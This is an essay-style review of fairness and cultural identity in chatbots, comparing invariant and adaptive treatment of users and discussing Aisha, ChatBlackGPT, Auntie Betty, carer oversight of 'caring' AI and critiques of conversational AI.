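Designers who want a chatbot to be fair have to decide whether it should behave differently depending on who is using it. *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (Lucy et al., 2024) describes two ideas of what fairness requires: invariance, where a system behaves identically towards every social group, and adaptation, where it changes its behaviour to suit each group.

The researchers varied the names, roles, places, dialect and style in requests to text-generating systems, and asked people how the systems should respond. People who wanted the responses to adapt to these changes mentioned social norms and cultural differences. Others wanted the responses to stay the same because they thought adapting was unnecessary, doubted a system could do it well, or feared it would make false assumptions.

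Both groups had a point. Identical treatment can erase differences that matter, as Farah found when ChatGPT recommended a Western kind of meditation. GPT-4's empathy gap also remained when Gabriel and colleagues told it to ignore race. But the models in *CompAIssionate Other* adapted to writers' identities by attributing unrelated troubles to those identities. A counterfactual test can detect a difference between two replies, but it can't determine whether the difference is justified.

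Whether a chatbot should take a user's race into account depends largely on the question and on how the chatbot knows the user's race. The safe dose of a painkiller is the same for a Black and a white adult of the same size and health, but advice on washing their hair may differ. If a woman says that she is Black and asks about her hair, a chatbot that uses this information is just responding to what she told it. If it guesses her race from a missing verb and recommends products on that basis, it is stereotyping her, even if the guess is right.

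OpenAI's new Spec has a section on how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to infer what users want. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to the user without overgeneralising. That is sensible, but it is hard to know when a generalisation has gone too far, and two users from the same group may disagree about where that point is.

### Chatbots made by and for Black communities

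A chatbot doesn't have to guess a user's race if people choose it knowing who it is for. Aisha, which Onyx Impact launched as a mobile app in June 2026, draws first on Black-led research and Black publishers such as The Root. Onyx Impact's chief executive, Esosa Osa, says Black reporters understand their own communities better than mainstream white outlets do (Golden, *Aisha AI Plans to Be the Next Game Changer for Black Journalist*).

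In a demonstration, Osa asked both Aisha and ChatGPT how to talk to her son about the police. Both stressed behaving in a set way, but only Aisha assumed that the family was Black, according to The Washington Informer. AFRO, a Black newspaper, quotes a manager at Onyx Impact calling Aisha's approach "Black forward, but not exclusive". The assumption saves a Black mother from having to explain her family's race, but a white father who asked the same question might get advice meant for a Black family.

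Aisha is less independent than it looks, because it passes more complicated questions to Claude. Onyx Impact can choose the sources and instructions, but any covert bias in Claude could still affect those answers. The group's servers run on hydroelectricity, which partly meets BEAM's objection to AI's use of electricity and water, but Claude presumably runs on other machines. Osa says Aisha is designed to inform people without keeping them on the app, but its home page has a counter that goes up every day people use it, which is a common way of keeping them on an app.

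Users' complaints are few and practical. Under The Washington Informer's article, one reader was disappointed that the app was not available in England and asked for one for people of African descent there. Another replied that Aisha was "actually awful", because it kept forgetting instructions over three weeks of work on a training course. The second comment is a reminder that a culturally informed assistant also has to work reliably, though two comments are very weak evidence about users in general.

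Black technologists released ChatBlackGPT on 19 June 2024. In *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants*, Egede, Al Haque and colleagues (2025) gave it and ChatGPT 271 questions related to Black people and the African diaspora, taken from a collection based on Reddit and TikTok. A program that rates tone found both sets of answers neutral or positive. ChatGPT's answers mostly suited American pupils in grades 8 to 10, while ChatBlackGPT's were harder to read and mostly suited grades 12 to 14, or college level, which could be a drawback for someone who needs medical or legal advice.

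Three of the researchers then closely read the answers to four questions. ChatBlackGPT gave more history, such as how America's historically Black colleges began, and named books and places. ChatGPT left out "Black" and "woman" even when the question had included them, and referred to Black communities as "the locals". Critics of invariance worry about this kind of erasure.

The pattern reversed on shopping, where ChatBlackGPT recommended Black-owned businesses to everyone and ChatGPT recommended them only when told the user was Black. Four questions are too few to establish a general difference between the chatbots, and no users took part, although Egede and colleagues plan surveys, interviews and workshops. Some Black users might like an answer that names their identity, while others might find it forced, as most of Wang and colleagues' interviewees did when a companion announced its own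 race.

A third chatbot, Auntie Betty, came out of one woman's unpaid care work. During the Covid lockdowns, people who couldn't get through to government helplines kept phoning Ottley, a Canadian community organiser, about vaccines, food and housing. She was also breastfeeding a baby and teaching a small child at home. In spring 2021, she and her team launched the chatbot to answer some of their questions, according to the Canadian magazine ByBlacks. The LAM Sisterhood, a storytelling collective in Kenya, created its persona, a generous Kenyan aunt who writes in English or a mix of English and Kiswahili. One member said that aunts in African families are "holders of love and care" and also a lot of fun.

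Auntie Betty suggests that a Black caring persona is not wrong in itself. She might seem to repeat the stereotype, because she is a Black woman whose whole purpose is to look after people, and white Southerners used to call Black servants "Aunt", as the name Aunt Jemima recalls. But Betty is an aunt to the people she helps, not to a white family that employs her. Her makers are named, and the later version sends users to health centres, food support and doctors of African or Caribbean descent. If critics object to servility and hidden workers, little of their criticism should apply to her.

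Canada's public health agency did not select the project for full funding, and the project came to depend on a company that provided its software for free. Some doctors might object that Auntie Betty did not encourage vaccination during a pandemic, although one who ran a vaccine information clinic supported the approach because it was non-judgemental. ByBlacks gives no figures on whether the chatbot changed anyone's health. The closest evidence is Langevin and colleagues' experiment with Ebony, in which a Black persona made little difference to women's trust.

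### Oversight by carers

Green, one of the Oxford critics of "care-washing", wants people who give and receive care to have a central place in governing AI presented as caring. Green also wants health and social care regulators to play a stronger part. Green's institute is working with FamTech.org, an American technology hub for the care economy, on minimum standards that companies can be held to. Another of the institute's projects draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care and aims to make AI and the organisations that build it answerable to the people they serve.

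This would give carers some power over products that rely on their moral authority. But people involved in care want different things. A daughter may want a microphone in her mother's room for safety, her mother may find it humiliating, and the aide who washes her may not want her employer listening. Technology companies also have their own interests, so it matters how much influence FamTech.org's members have over the standards.

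Green discusses how women are undervalued but doesn't discuss race. In the United States, where most direct care workers are people of colour, the standards could still mainly reflect the views of managers and better-off relatives, who find it easier to attend meetings. Paying aides for their time would help, and so would giving them a vote, because a company can otherwise consult them and then ignore them. Both changes would make oversight slower and more expensive.

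### Replacing the chatbot

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) questions whether AI should be conversational at all. It draws on feminist ethics that treats care as a continuing relationship involving responsibility, reciprocity and the chance to repair harm. A chatbot can sound attentive without offering any of these. A patient can hold a clinician responsible for bad advice, but people who follow a chatbot's bad advice tend to get the blame themselves.

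They add that companion chatbots often emphasise race in their personas, and that such stereotypes matter more in a conversation that invites trust and intimacy. They would prefer separate tools designed for particular tasks. They accept that mental health programs with a narrow purpose and clear limits can do some good, but don't think this justifies using a general chatbot as a therapist.

Ghosh and colleagues also object that companies are automating writing and advice first, when many people would prefer help with the laundry. They argue that this order reflects a habit of devaluing domestic labour.

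In Roberts's terms, chatbots have taken on the spiritual part of care. If an employer uses a chatbot to keep patients company, an aide could be left with only the lifting and washing.

Later events have weakened some of their evidence. They cite a projection that outsourcing firms in the Philippines will lose almost 90 per cent of their workforce to automation, but the industry was still adding workers in 2025. Their main argument, however, would hold even if chatbots destroyed no jobs.

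Replacing chatbots with tools such as tick-box symptom checkers would remove some of the patterns that critics describe. A tick-box checker has no voice or manner that could resemble a servant's, and it doesn't write stories about Maria. It also can't misread a sentence with a missing verb, because users don't type sentences. But workers may still have been paid very little to label the data behind it, and it may still give worse advice to some groups.

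A form could also worsen the problem that decolonial critics describe. Like the nine questions of the PHQ-9, it fixes in advance what can count as a symptom, whereas a user can at least tell a chatbot that its suggestion makes no sense in her family. Some people would also lose a listener they had chosen. The problem Riley confided to a chatbot, for example, might not have appeared among a form's checkboxes.
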